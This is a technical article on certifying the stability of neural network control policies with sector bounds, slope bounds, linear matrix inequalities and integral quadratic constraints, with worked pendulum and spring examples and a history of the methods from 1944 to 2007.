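# Sector and derivative bounds on neural network policies as quadratic constraints for safety certification

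## What has to be certified, and how a quadratic inequality can stand in for a neural network

Sector and derivative bounds limit how strongly a function's output responds to its input. Control engineers have used them since the 1940s to prove that a feedback system is stable when one of its components is too complicated, or too poorly known, to analyse exactly. A neural network that steers a vehicle or drives a motor is such a component. Its designer can know every weight and still have no direct way to work out what the machine will do from every starting state. The method described here bounds the network's response, writes the bounds as quadratic inequalities, and tests whether the machine would be safe with any function that satisfies them in place of the network. If the test succeeds, it gives a certificate, which is a proof of safety for all starting states in some set.

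### A small network that balances a pendulum

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, trained a network by reinforcement learning to balance an inverted pendulum. Their pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor at the pivot, and it moves according to

$$ml^2\,\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta - \mu\,\dot\theta + \mathrm{sat}(u).$$

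Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\mu = 0.5$ is the friction coefficient, $u$ is the torque that the network outputs, and the function sat limits that torque to 0.7 Nm in either direction. The network takes the angle and angular velocity as inputs and has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units. It has no bias terms, so its output is zero when the pendulum is upright and still. It has 1,120 weights in total, which is very few by current standards.

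Gravity exerts a torque of about 0.736 Nm on a pendulum of this size when it is horizontal, slightly more than the motor can supply. If the pendulum starts at rest at 80 degrees, it falls whatever torque the network outputs. So the network can succeed from only some starting states, and the practical problem is to find out which.

A simulation computes the pendulum's motion from one starting angle and velocity and shows whether it comes upright within a few seconds. It doesn't cover the rest of the continuum of starting states, or what happens later. As Yin and colleagues point out, Monte Carlo simulation can probe stability but gives no formal guarantee. Adding more random samples may not help much. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, warn that uniform sampling may miss thin regions of failure,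 because such regions can occupy a negligible share of the volume. They instead searched for failures on a similar pendulum by following gradients towards the worst case. In one experiment the search found no violation in a region of area 13.1 (in radians times radians per second), while their verifier could prove the property only on an area of 12.5. They attribute the gap to looseness in the verifier. They may well be right, but the search could also have missed a violation.

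### Plant, policy and Lyapunov function

The *plant* is the physical system under control, modeled as $\dot x = f(x,u)$. The state $x$ contains the quantities that determine the future motion, which for the pendulum are $(\theta, \dot\theta)$, and $u$ is the control action. The *policy* is the learned function $u = \pi(x)$. Connecting the two gives the *closed loop*, $\dot x = f(x, \pi(x))$. An *equilibrium* $x_*$ is a state where the closed loop stays if it starts there, so $f(x_*, \pi(x_*)) = 0$. A discrete-time model instead gives the next state, $x(k+1) = f(x(k),u(k))$, and at an equilibrium the next state equals the present one. Yin and colleagues use a discrete-time model with steps of 0.02 s. Any proof is about the model, so if the real friction differs from the assumed value, the proof carries over to the plant only if the analysis allowed for that error.

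The *Jacobian* of the policy is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with entries $\partial \pi_i / \partial x_j$. For the pendulum it has one row with two entries, the change in torque per radian of angle and the change in torque per unit of angular velocity. Both vary with the state because tanh units flatten out as their inputs grow. *Derivative bounds* are lower and upper limits on each entry that hold over a stated region. In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) based a certificate for a whole policy on such bounds. Their intuition is that a stable controller in the real world should be smooth, meaning that small changes in its measurements lead to small changes in its actions.

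To prove that a closed loop settles down, we look for a *Lyapunov function* $V(x)$, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. Tedrake's *Underactuated Robotics* (2024) introduces the idea with an unpowered hanging pendulum. Its motion has no practical formula as a function of the starting state, but its mechanical energy changes at the rate $-b\dot\theta^2$, where $b$ is the friction coefficient, so the energy never rises and the pendulum must come to rest. Energy does not work for the upright pendulum, because potential energy is greatest there. The usual candidate is instead quadratic, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, with the equilibrium at the origin and $P$ a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that $x^\top P x > 0$ for every nonzero $x$.

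The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function gives a way to find part of it. In Tedrake's one-dimensional example, $\dot x = -x + x^3$, the choice $V = \tfrac12 x^2$ gives

$$\dot V = x(-x + x^3) = -x^2 + x^4,$$

which is negative whenever $0 < |x| < 1$. A trajectory that starts inside this interval cannot leave it, since it would have to pass through a higher value of $V$, and so it converges to zero. The points $x = \pm 1$ are themselves equilibria, so here the estimate is exact. In higher dimensions the set $\{x : x^\top P x \le c\}$ is an ellipsoid, and it usually fits inside the true region with room to spare.

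### Convergence, bounded response and state limits

Convergence is a statement about an undisturbed closed loop. Wind and sensor noise keep pushing a real one, and for those the usual measure is the *L2 gain*. Let $d$ be the disturbance and $e$ the output that one cares about, and measure the size of a signal by the square root of its energy, $\|e\|_2 = \sqrt{\int |e(t)|^2\,dt}$. The L2 gain is the worst-case ratio

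$$\gamma = \sup_{d \neq 0} \frac{\|e\|_2}{\|d\|_2}$$

for a closed loop that starts at its equilibrium. Jin and Lavaei use a finite gain as their criterion of stability. In their setting the disturbance is the random exploration that a learning policy adds to its own actions.

A function much like a Lyapunov function proves a gain bound. Junnarkar and colleagues require a non-negative $V$ with $V(0) = 0$ that satisfies, over any number of steps $K$,

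$$V(x_K) - V(x_0) \le \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(\gamma^2 |d_k|^2 - |e_k|^2\right).$$

When the system starts at the equilibrium, $V(x_0)$ is zero. Since $V(x_K)$ cannot be negative, the total energy of the output is at most $\gamma^2$ times that of the disturbance. The pendulum example uses $\gamma = 100$, which rules out a runaway response but still allows large swings.

Junnarkar and colleagues therefore prove separately that the state stays within limits. From any start in the certified region, and under any disturbance of at most 0.075 Nm, the state never leaves that region. Neither this property nor convergence implies the other. A pendulum may swing far enough to hit a wall before it comes upright. Conversely, Tedrake considers $\dot x = -x + x^3 + \alpha$ with an unknown constant $\alpha$ between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$, and shows that a state that starts with $|x| \le \sqrt{2/3}$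 stays there for every such $\alpha$. A nonzero $\alpha$ moves the equilibrium, so the state does not settle at zero. When only the limits matter, it is enough to find a *barrier function*, which never increases along trajectories, is negative at the start and is positive throughout the states to avoid.

### The sector bound and the slope bound

Let a policy have one input $x$ and one output $q = \pi(x)$, with $\pi(0) = 0$. It satisfies the *sector bound* $[a,b]$ if its graph lies between the lines $q = ax$ and $q = bx$. A single inequality covers positive and negative $x$ alike:

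$$(q - ax)(bx - q) \ge 0.$$

The product is non-negative exactly when $q$ lies between $ax$ and $bx$, whichever of the two is larger. Multiplying out gives

$$-ab\,x^2 + (a+b)\,xq - q^2 \ge 0,$$

which in matrix form is

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ q \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} -ab & \tfrac{a+b}{2} \\ \tfrac{a+b}{2} & -1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ q \end{bmatrix} \ge 0.$$

Jin and Lavaei write the matrix with every entry doubled, which doesn't affect the inequality. The tanh function lies in the sector $[0,1]$. At $x = 2$, for instance, $q = \tanh(x) \approx 0.964$ and the product $q(x - q)$ is $0.964 \times 1.036$, or about 1.

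This is the simplest *quadratic constraint*, a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies. The later analysis uses only this inequality. Every function in the same sector satisfies it, including functions that change over time, so any proof based on it alone holds for all of them. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) applies the same reasoning inside a network, replacing each activation function with the constraints it imposes on its input and output. Anything proved for the replacement also holds for the original network.

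A *slope bound* $[m, L]$ is a stronger condition. It requires the line through any two points of the graph to have a slope between $m$ and $L$. For inputs $x_1, x_2$ with outputs $q_1, q_2$,

$$\big((q_1 - q_2) - m(x_1 - x_2)\big)\big(L(x_1 - x_2) - (q_1 - q_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

The slope bound applies the sector inequality to the difference between every pair of points on the graph, whereas the sector bound compares each point only with one reference point, here the origin. If the function is differentiable, the slope bound is equivalent to $m \le \pi'(x) \le L$, and the larger of $|m|$ and $|L|$ is an upper bound on its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change.

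Setting $x_2 = 0$ turns a slope bound into a sector bound with the same limits, but a sector bound does not imply a slope bound. For example, the function $q = \tfrac12 x\,(1 + \sin 10x)$ stays in the sector $[0,1]$, but its slope is about 16.2 at $x = \pi$ and reaches larger values further out. A sector bound also depends on its reference point, so it has to be recomputed if the equilibrium moves, whereas a slope bound gives a sector around any point of the graph. For policies with several inputs, Jin and Lavaei (2018) derived a larger set of quadratic constraints from derivative bounds.

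### From the constraint to a proof: the S-procedure

Suppose that the plant is linear, $\dot x = Ax + Bq$, and that the policy reads one measured combination of the states, $y = Cx$, and returns $q = \pi(y)$ in the sector $[a,b]$. For $V = x^\top P x$ the rate of change is

$$\dot V = 2x^\top P(Ax + Bq).$$

$\dot V$ cannot be negative for every nonzero pair $(x,q)$, because for almost any fixed $x$, a large enough $q$ of the right sign makes it positive. The proof has to use the sector bound, which excludes those values of $q$.

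The *S-procedure* is the standard way to do it. Write $S(x,q) = (q - aCx)(bCx - q)$ for the sector expression and look for a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a *multiplier*, such that

$$\dot V(x,q) + \lambda\,S(x,q) < 0 \quad \text{for all } (x,q) \neq (0,0).$$

For any pair that the policy can produce, $S \ge 0$, so $\lambda S \ge 0$ and $\dot V \le \dot V + \lambda S$. The right-hand side is negative, so $\dot V$ is negative. The argument does not depend on the formula for $\pi$, so $V$ decreases for every function in the sector. If the sector bound holds only over a limited region, one must also show that the state stays in that region.

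The multiplier converts a conditional statement ("$\dot V$ is negative wherever $S \ge 0$") into an unconditional one about a single quadratic form. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, call it obvious that the unconditional statement implies the conditional one. The converse is harder to prove. With one constraint, if $\dot V$ is negative at every nonzero pair with $S \ge 0$, and $S$ is strictly positive somewhere, then a suitable $\lambda$ exists. With several constraints, each with its own multiplier, the conditional statement can be true even though no multipliers prove it. This may affect the certificate for a network with many units, because such a network brings many constraints.

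### Linear matrix inequalities and why the search is convex

Collecting the terms of $\dot V + \lambda S$ into one matrix turns the condition into

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA - \lambda ab\,C^\top C & PB + \lambda\tfrac{a+b}{2}C^\top \\ B^\top P + \lambda\tfrac{a+b}{2}C & -\lambda \end{bmatrix} \prec 0, \qquad P \succ 0,\ \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\prec 0$ means negative definite and $\succ 0$ positive definite. For the symmetric sector $[-1,1]$ the terms in $a+b$ vanish, and what remains is the example with which Boyd and colleagues illustrate the S-procedure.

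The matrix depends linearly on the unknowns, which are the entries of $P$ and the number $\lambda$, so the condition is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI). An LMI in general form requires a matrix $F_0 + y_1F_1 + \dots + y_mF_m$ to be positive definite, where the $F_i$ are known symmetric matrices and the $y_i$ are unknown numbers. The set of solutions is convex. If $(P_1, \lambda_1)$ and $(P_2, \lambda_2)$ both satisfy the inequality, their average gives the average of two negative definite matrices, which is also negative definite. A solver therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum, and it either finds a solution or establishes that none exists. If none exists, no quadratic $V$ works with these constraints, but the closed loop may still be stable.

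A *semidefinite program* (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. Boyd and colleagues emphasize that algorithms solve such programs in polynomial time. The linear function lets the analyst look for the best certificate among those that satisfy the LMI. Yin and colleagues, for example, minimize the trace of $P$, the sum of its diagonal entries, which tends to enlarge the certified ellipsoid $x^\top P x \le 1$.

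The problem is convex only if the bounds $a$ and $b$ are fixed beforehand, because otherwise the entry $\lambda ab$ would multiply unknowns together. Users therefore choose the bounds by trial. For example, Junnarkar and colleagues try local sector bounds for the nonlinear parts of their pendulum on a grid with steps of 0.1, and keep the bounds that give the largest region.

### A worked example

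The smallest interesting case has one state:

$$\dot x = -x + q, \qquad q \text{ in the sector } [a,b].$$

Left alone, the plant returns to zero. The policy can speed this up or work against it. Let $V = px^2$ with $p > 0$, so that $\dot V = -2px^2 + 2pxq$. The LMI becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} -2p - \lambda ab & p + \lambda\tfrac{a+b}{2} \\ p + \lambda\tfrac{a+b}{2} & -\lambda \end{bmatrix} \prec 0.$$

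The lower right entry has to be negative, so $\lambda > 0$, and dividing everything by $\lambda$ allows us to set $\lambda = 1$. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with a negative lower right entry is negative definite exactly when its determinant is positive. Here the determinant is

$$2p + ab - \left(p + \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)^2,$$

a downward parabola in $p$. Its peak lies at $p = 1 - \tfrac{a+b}{2}$, where it reaches $(1-a)(1-b)$.

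If $b < 1$, then $a < 1$, the peak is positive, and this $p$ is positive as required, so the LMI is feasible. If $b \ge 1$ and $a \le 1$, the peak is zero or negative and no $p$ works. If $a$ and $b$ both exceed 1, the peak is positive but occurs at a negative $p$, and the determinant is negative for every $p > 0$. The LMI is therefore feasible exactly when $b < 1$.

In this example, the test certifies every sector that any method could. When $b \ge 1$, the sector contains the policy $q = bx$, which gives $\dot x = (b-1)x$. The state then stays constant or grows, so no method could certify the whole sector. The lower limit $a$ doesn't matter in continuous time, because stronger negative feedback only returns the state to zero faster. If a computer instead updates the state in steps of 0.02 s by $x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.02\,(-x(k) + q(k))$, certification also requires $a > -99$, because with stronger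 feedback each step can overshoot zero and leave the state farther from it than before.

Take $a = -3$ and $b = 0.5$. Then $p = 1 + 1.25 = 2.25$, and the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -4.5 + 1.5 & 2.25 - 1.25 \\ 2.25 - 1.25 & -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is 2, which agrees with $(1-a)(1-b) = 4 \times 0.5$, and its eigenvalues are about $-0.59$ and $-3.41$. Written out, the certificate is the identity

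$$\dot V + S = -2x^2 - (x - q)^2.$$

We can check this on the policy $q = -3\tanh x$, which lies in the sector. At $x = 1$ the output is $q \approx -2.28$, so $\dot V \approx -14.78$ and $S \approx 1.99$. Their sum is about $-12.79$, which matches the right-hand side.

The identity also bounds how fast the state decays. Since $q$ lies between $-3x$ and $0.5x$, it is at least $0.5|x|$ away from $x$, so $\dot V \le -2.25x^2 = -V$. The state therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/2}$, which is the exact rate under the slowest policy in the sector, $q = 0.5x$.

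The method is far from exact on the pendulum. Junnarkar and colleagues certified a gain bound in two ways, using the same closed loop, with a small recurrent network as the policy, and the same function $V$. Their LMI test certified the bound on a region of area 0.16 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. A verifier that splits the region into pieces and bounds the actual functions on each piece certified an area of 8.2, about 51 times as large. The LMI test took about two seconds and the verifier nine minutes. Only part of the loss comes from the network, because the LMI test also replaced the sine in the gravity term and the limit on the motor torque with sector bounds. When they instead certified stability under an error of up to 25 percent in the applied torque, the verifier's area was 7.6 times as large as the LMI test's.

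## Sector and slope conditions before deep learning, 1944 to 2007

### Lur'e's problem and two false conjectures

In 1944 Lur'e and Postnikov studied a known linear system in feedback with one nonlinear function, and asked when the closed loop is stable if only limits on that function are known. This is the loop from the S-procedure argument, with a general function $f$ in place of the policy:

$$\dot x = Ax + B f(y), \qquad y = Cx, \qquad f(0) = 0.$$

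*Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017), lecture slides from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, traces the history from this problem through two false conjectures to Popov's solution in 1960.

Aizerman's conjecture (1949) and Kalman's conjecture (1957) both propose that a nonlinear closed loop can be shown stable by testing only linear feedback. Suppose that $f$ satisfies the sector bound $k_1 < f(y)/y < k_2$ for every $y \neq 0$, and that the linear closed loop with $f(y) = ky$ is asymptotically stable for every constant $k$ between $k_1$ and $k_2$. Aizerman conjectured that the nonlinear closed loop then converges to the origin from every starting state. Kalman's conjecture replaces the sector bound with a bound on the derivative, $k_1 < f'(y) < k_2$, and has the same conclusion. Any function that meets Kalman's condition also meets Aizerman's, so Kalman's conjecture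 covers fewer functions and is harder to refute.

Kalman's conjecture holds for continuous-time systems with up to three states but fails from four states on. In discrete time it holds only for systems with a single state. *Phase limitations of multipliers at harmonics* (2021) adds a counterexample with a third-order system and a delay. This doesn't contradict the three-state result, because the delay makes the system's future depend on a stretch of past signal as well as its three current states. In a typical counterexample, a stable equilibrium coexists with a steady oscillation, so a simulation that starts near the equilibrium converges to it and doesn't reveal the oscillation.

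### Why constant gains are not enough

A mass on a spring with a little friction shows what the straight-line test misses. Let

$$\ddot x = -0.2\,\dot x - k x,$$

with the stiffness $k$ somewhere between 1 and 4. For every constant $k$ in this range the swings die away like $e^{-0.1t}$. Now let the stiffness alternate, with $k = 1$ for 1.48 seconds while the mass moves outward and $k = 4$ for 0.81 seconds while it returns. A mass that leaves the centre at speed 1 gets as far as 0.86, and the stiffer spring then pulls it back through the centre at speed 1.59. Each later pass is again 1.59 times as fast as the one before. So a gain that never leaves a range of stable values can still destabilize the loop by changing at the right moments.

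A fixed nonlinear spring cannot do this. If the restoring force is $f(x)$, the energy $\tfrac12 \dot x^2 + \int_0^x f(s)\,ds$ falls at the rate $0.2\,\dot x^2$, because the spring returns all the energy it stores. But along any trajectory a fixed function acts as a time-varying gain, $f(y(t))/y(t)$, and in larger systems this gain can vary with the right timing to sustain an oscillation.

Showing that the loop is stable for every linear policy within a neural network policy's derivative bounds therefore does not generally prove that it is stable with the network itself. Aizerman's claim holds for some plants, such as the positive systems that certificates from 2024 onward rely on. For other plants, the proof has to use the nonlinear function's bounds directly.

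### The circle and Popov criteria

The classical criteria describe the plant by its transfer function $G(s)$. At $s = j\omega$ this is a complex number that gives the amplification and phase shift of a sine wave with frequency $\omega$. Assume that $G$ is stable and that the loop feeds back $-\varphi(y)$, with $\varphi$ in the sector $[0,K]$. The *circle criterion* guarantees stability if

$$\operatorname{Re} G(j\omega) > -\frac1K \quad \text{for all } \omega.$$

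For a general sector $[a,b]$, the boundary becomes a circle in the complex plane, which gives the circle criterion its name. The criterion allows $\varphi$ to change arbitrarily with time within the sector. In the spring example, we include the lowest stiffness, 1, in the plant, so that $G(s) = 1/(s^2 + 0.2s + 1)$ and the remaining stiffness lies in $[0,K]$. The smallest real part of $G$ is $-1/0.44$, so the criterion certifies stability when the stiffness varies between 1 and any upper limit below 1.44. The switching trick, with its timing adjusted, produces growing swings only when the upper limit is above about 1.73, so the criterion is conservative by about 0.29.

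The *Popov criterion* assumes in addition that $\varphi$ does not change with time. It asks for some number $\eta$ with

$$\operatorname{Re}\big[(1 + j\omega \eta)\,G(j\omega)\big] > -\frac1K \quad \text{for all } \omega.$$

The extra term comes from the integral $\int \dot y\,\varphi(y)\,dt$. For a fixed function, this integral depends only on where $y$ starts and ends, just as the energy stored in a spring depends only on its extension. It therefore vanishes over a motion that starts and ends at zero, and an analyst can add any multiple of it to the argument at no cost. In the spring example $\eta = 5$ gives

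$$\operatorname{Re}\big[(1+5j\omega)\,G(j\omega)\big] = \frac{1}{(1-\omega^2)^2 + 0.04\,\omega^2} > 0,$$

which certifies every fixed spring law in the sector, however large $K$ is.

The improvement from Popov's criterion isn't always so large. In *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Megretski and Rantzer (1995) compared the circle and Popov criteria on the plant $P(s) = s^2/(s^3+2s^2+2s+1)$. They fed its output back with gain $k$ through a saturation, which cuts the signal off at $\pm 1$. Without the saturation, the loop is stable for every positive $k$. With it, the circle criterion proves stability for $k < 8.12$ and the Popov criterion for $k < 8.90$.

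### Zames-Falb multipliers

Neither criterion uses the fact that a saturation never decreases. O'Shea found a way to use it, and Zames and Falb put his idea on a formal footing in 1968. Let $w(t) = \varphi(v(t))$, where $\varphi$ is non-decreasing and $\varphi(0) = 0$. Its antiderivative $F$ is then convex and lies above its tangents, so for any two inputs $a$ and $b$

$$\varphi(a)(a-b) \ge F(a) - F(b).$$

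Take $a = v(t)$ and $b = v(t-\tau)$ and integrate over all time. The two terms on the right cancel, because shifting a signal does not change its integral, and what remains is

$$\int w(t)\,v(t)\,dt \ \ge\ \int w(t)\,v(t-\tau)\,dt \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

The output matches the present input at least as well as it matches any time-shifted copy of that input. If $\varphi$ is also odd, like tanh, the same argument with $b = -v(t-\tau)$ shows that the left side is at least the absolute value of the right.

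Averaging over many shifts gives a family of inequalities, one for each weighting function $h(\tau)$ whose absolute value integrates to at most 1. If $H$ is the Fourier transform of $h$, the factor $1 + H(j\omega)$, or its complex conjugate, replaces Popov's $1 + j\omega \eta$. This factor is called a *Zames-Falb multiplier*. It is a function of frequency, whereas the multiplier $\lambda$ in the S-procedure is a single number. For a function with slopes between 0 and $k$, replacing $v$ with $v - w/k$ makes the inequality stronger.

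In the saturation example, Megretski and Rantzer chose $H(j\omega) = -1/(1+j\omega)$. The quantity to check then has the same sign as

$$\operatorname{Re}\frac{j\omega}{1-\omega^2+j\omega} = \frac{\omega^2}{(1-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2},$$

which is never negative, and stability follows for every $k > 0$. That is all there is to prove here, whereas the Popov criterion had stopped at 8.90.

The derivation requires that $\varphi$ never decrease, so that $F$ is convex, and that $\varphi$ not change with time, so that the two integrals of $F$ cancel. A tanh unit with fixed weights meets both conditions, but a whole policy usually doesn't, because its output may rise with a measurement in one region and fall in another. The off-by-one IQC, a related discrete-time constraint, compares each sample only with its neighbour and is used again in the local certificates of the 2020s.

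Carrasco, Heath and Lanzon, in *Equivalence between classes of multipliers for slope-restricted nonlinearities*, found that several other classes of multipliers added nothing to the Zames-Falb class. Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, proved that the stability test based on Zames-Falb multipliers is necessary as well as sufficient for an enlarged set of feedback loops with a repeated (Kronecker) structure, and showed how to construct a destabilizing function when the test fails. This result doesn't by itself establish whether the test is also necessary for a single ordinary loop.

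### Integral quadratic constraints as a common language

By the 1990s control theory had many such criteria, each with its own proof and technical conditions. Yakubovich had named integral quadratic constraints in the 1970s and applied the S-procedure to several of them at once. Megretski and Rantzer, in their 1995 report and a journal paper of 1997, turned the idea into a general framework. Let $\Delta$ be the troublesome component, with input $v$ and output $w$, and let hats denote Fourier transforms. The component satisfies the *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC) defined by a matrix function $\Pi$ if

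$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat w(j\omega) \end{bmatrix}^{*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat w(j\omega) \end{bmatrix} d\omega \ge 0$$

for every input of finite energy. The sector bound is the case where $\Pi$ is a constant matrix. Popov's condition and the Zames-Falb multipliers give matrices that vary with frequency, and further choices describe delays, unknown constants and gains that change slowly.

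The stability theorem concerns the loop $v = Gw + f$, $w = \Delta(v) + e$, where $G$ is linear and stable, $\Delta$ has finite gain, and $e$ and $f$ are disturbances. It has three conditions:

- For every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the loop with $\tau\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$ has well-defined solutions that do not depend on future inputs.
- Every such $\tau\Delta$ satisfies the IQC defined by $\Pi$.
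- For some $\varepsilon > 0$ and all frequencies,

$$\begin{bmatrix} G(j\omega) \\ I \end{bmatrix}^{*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{bmatrix} G(j\omega) \\ I \end{bmatrix} \preceq -\varepsilon I.$$

The loop then has a finite L2 gain from disturbances to signals. For an unstable plant such as the upright pendulum, the analyst first moves a stabilizing linear feedback term from the policy into $G$.

The proof multiplies the troublesome component $\Delta$ by a factor $\tau$ and raises $\tau$ gradually from 0 to 1. At $\tau = 0$ there is no feedback, so the loop is stable. The second and third conditions together give a bound $c_0$, the same for every $\tau$, on how strongly the loop can amplify a disturbance. If the loop is stable at one value of $\tau$, it is also stable at any value less than $1/(c_0\|G\|\|\Delta\|)$ away, where the norms are L2 gains. Because this distance is the same for every $\tau$,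 a finite number of steps reaches $\tau = 1$.

The Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma converts the third condition, which must hold at infinitely many frequencies, into a linear matrix inequality. If the only constraint is a sector bound, this is the same matrix inequality that the S-procedure gives, so the S-procedure inequality is the circle criterion in another form. If a component satisfies several IQCs, the solver looks for non-negative weights $x_1,\dots,x_n$ such that $x_1\Pi_1 + \dots + x_n\Pi_n$ passes the test. Megretski and Rantzer add that if no such weights exist, some bounded operator satisfies all the IQCs and destabilizes the loop. This operator may have memory and may be very different from the actual component, so a failed test is a reason to look for more constraints.

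Popov and Zames-Falb constraints generally hold only over an infinite time span. Megretski and Rantzer call such constraints *soft*, and those that hold up to every finite time *hard*. With soft constraints, the matrix $P$ from the LMI still defines a quadratic function, but that function can be negative and need not decrease steadily, so it cannot directly supply a certified ellipsoid of starting states. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, by Seiler, Packard and Balas, reworks the theorem in terms of dissipation inequalities, which bound the change in a stored quantity over time. The gain proof of Junnarkar and colleagues uses the same kind of bound.

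### From derivative bounds to an average Jacobian

All the nonlinear functions so far had one input and one output. A policy with several of each needs another tool, and the mean-value theorem provides one. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $\pi$, then for any state $x$ and equilibrium $x_*$

$$\pi(x) - \pi(x_*) = \bar J\,(x - x_*), \qquad \bar J = \int_0^1 J\big(x_* + s(x-x_*)\big)\,ds.$$

The matrix $\bar J$ averages the Jacobian along the straight line from $x_*$ to $x$. An average cannot leave the limits of the values that go into it, so every entry of $\bar J$ obeys the derivative bounds, provided that they hold along the whole line. With the equilibrium at the origin and a linear plant, the closed loop therefore follows

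$$\dot x = (A + B\,\Delta(t)\,C)\,x,$$

where the matrix $\Delta(t)$ is unknown but always lies in the box that the bounds define. This is a *linear differential inclusion*: a family of linear systems, any of which may apply at any moment. Boyd and colleagues treat such inclusions at length.

In the 2000s, designers of observers, which estimate a plant's state from incomplete measurements, adopted the same identity and called it the differential mean-value theorem. Suppose the plant is $\dot x = Ax + g(x)$ with measurement $y = Cx$, and the observer corrects its estimate by a gain $L$ times the measurement error. The estimation error $\epsilon$ then obeys $\dot \epsilon = (A - LC + \bar J(t))\,\epsilon$, where $\bar J(t)$ is the average Jacobian of $g$ along the line segment between the true state and the estimate. If $L$ drives the error to zero for every $\bar J(t)$ within the derivative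 bounds, it also does so for the nonlinear plant.

To prove that all trajectories of the inclusion converge, it is enough to find one positive definite matrix $P$ with

$$P(A + B\Delta_i C) + (A + B\Delta_i C)^\top P \prec 0$$

at every corner $\Delta_i$ of the box. The left side is linear in $\Delta_i$ apart from a constant, so the inequality also holds everywhere between the corners. Testing constant gains would allow a different $P$ at each corner. The single $P$ is what rules out destabilization by switching. For the spring with stiffness between 1 and $b$, such a $P$ exists exactly when $b < 1.44$, the same limit as for the circle criterion.

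Megretski and Rantzer showed that a suitable constant IQC certifies exactly the same systems with the same $P$. Its matrix inequality can be much smaller when the plant has many states, but it still has a block for every corner. The pendulum policy has two partial derivatives, so its box has 4 corners. A policy with 12 inputs and 4 outputs has 48 partial derivatives, so its box has $2^{48}$ corners, about 280 trillion. In 2018, Jin and Lavaei judged the existing descriptions of functions with several inputs and outputs insufficient for their certificate.

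### The first IQC analyses of learning controllers

Almost two decades earlier, a group at Colorado State University had applied IQCs to neural networks that learn while they control a plant. Kretchmar's *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (2000) explains that robust control guarantees stability for the model and for plants close to it, but produces a cautious controller that never improves. Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, but it may pass through many unstable controllers before it finds a good one, and in Kretchmar's example a learner controlling a helicopter rotor might crash tens of thousands of helicopters in the process.

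Anderson, Young and colleagues left a conventional controller in place and added a neural network's output to the controller's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability* describes a network with one layer of tanh units between two layers of weights. For the stability analysis only, they replaced each tanh unit with the IQC for odd functions with slopes between 0 and 1. They used the multiplier $1 + p/(j\omega+1)$ and had the solver find a value of $p$ between $-1$ and 1. With fixed weights, this is enough to prove what they called static stability.

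During learning the weights change as well, which they treated as uncertain gains that vary with time. For each weight, the change $\psi(t)$ from its value at the time of the analysis had to satisfy

$$|\psi(t)| \le \beta, \qquad |\dot\psi(t)| \le \alpha,$$

where $\beta$ limits how far the weight may move and $\alpha$ how fast. The limit on speed matters for the reason that the spring example showed: a gain has to change quickly, and in time with the motion, to feed a growing oscillation. Megretski and Rantzer's IQCs for slowly varying gains make this quantitative. As the permitted rate falls to zero they approach the constraints for an unknown constant, and as it grows they approach those for an arbitrarily varying gain.

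These limits define a box around the current weights within which the proof is valid. The learner may change the weights inside the box, subject to the rate limit. When the weights reach an edge, learning pauses until a new stability analysis finds a new box around them. The guarantee thus covers all of training, provided the plant stays within the uncertainty that the analysis assumed. Kretchmar, Young and colleagues (2001), in *Robust reinforcement learning control*, demonstrated the procedure on a simple control task.

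The dissertation tests its method on a first-order positioning system, a mass with a spring and damper, a distillation column, and the heating and ventilation of a building. The distillation column is the most informative test because its control variables interact strongly and small model errors can badly degrade control. On a simulated column that differed from the model, a controller designed for the model alone had a summed squared error of 0.646. A robust controller reduced this to 0.286, and adding the constrained learner reduced it to 0.243. An unconstrained learner eventually performed as well, but was unstable at times before then. On this task, therefore, the IQCs did not worsen final performance, though most of the improvement came from the robust controller, and learning reduced the remaining error by only 15 percent.

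Anderson and colleagues planned to extend the method to recurrent networks, whose internal memory can make up for measurements that do not reveal the full state. Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007) published that extension in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*. In a dissertation from the same group, Knight (2008) was still looking for ways to reduce the number of "expensive stability analysis computations".

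This amount of computation probably explains why the method was limited to small networks. Each tanh unit and each changing weight adds a constraint with its own filter, and the matrix $P$ has to cover the states of all these filters as well as those of the plant. The pendulum network of Yin and colleagues has 64 tanh units and 1,120 weights. With one filter state for each, $P$ would have 1,186 rows and about 704,000 unknown entries, compared with 3 unknown entries for the pendulum alone. The learner would also have to solve for $P$ again each time its weights reached the edge of a box.

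## 2018: from bounded partial derivatives to a quadratic constraint

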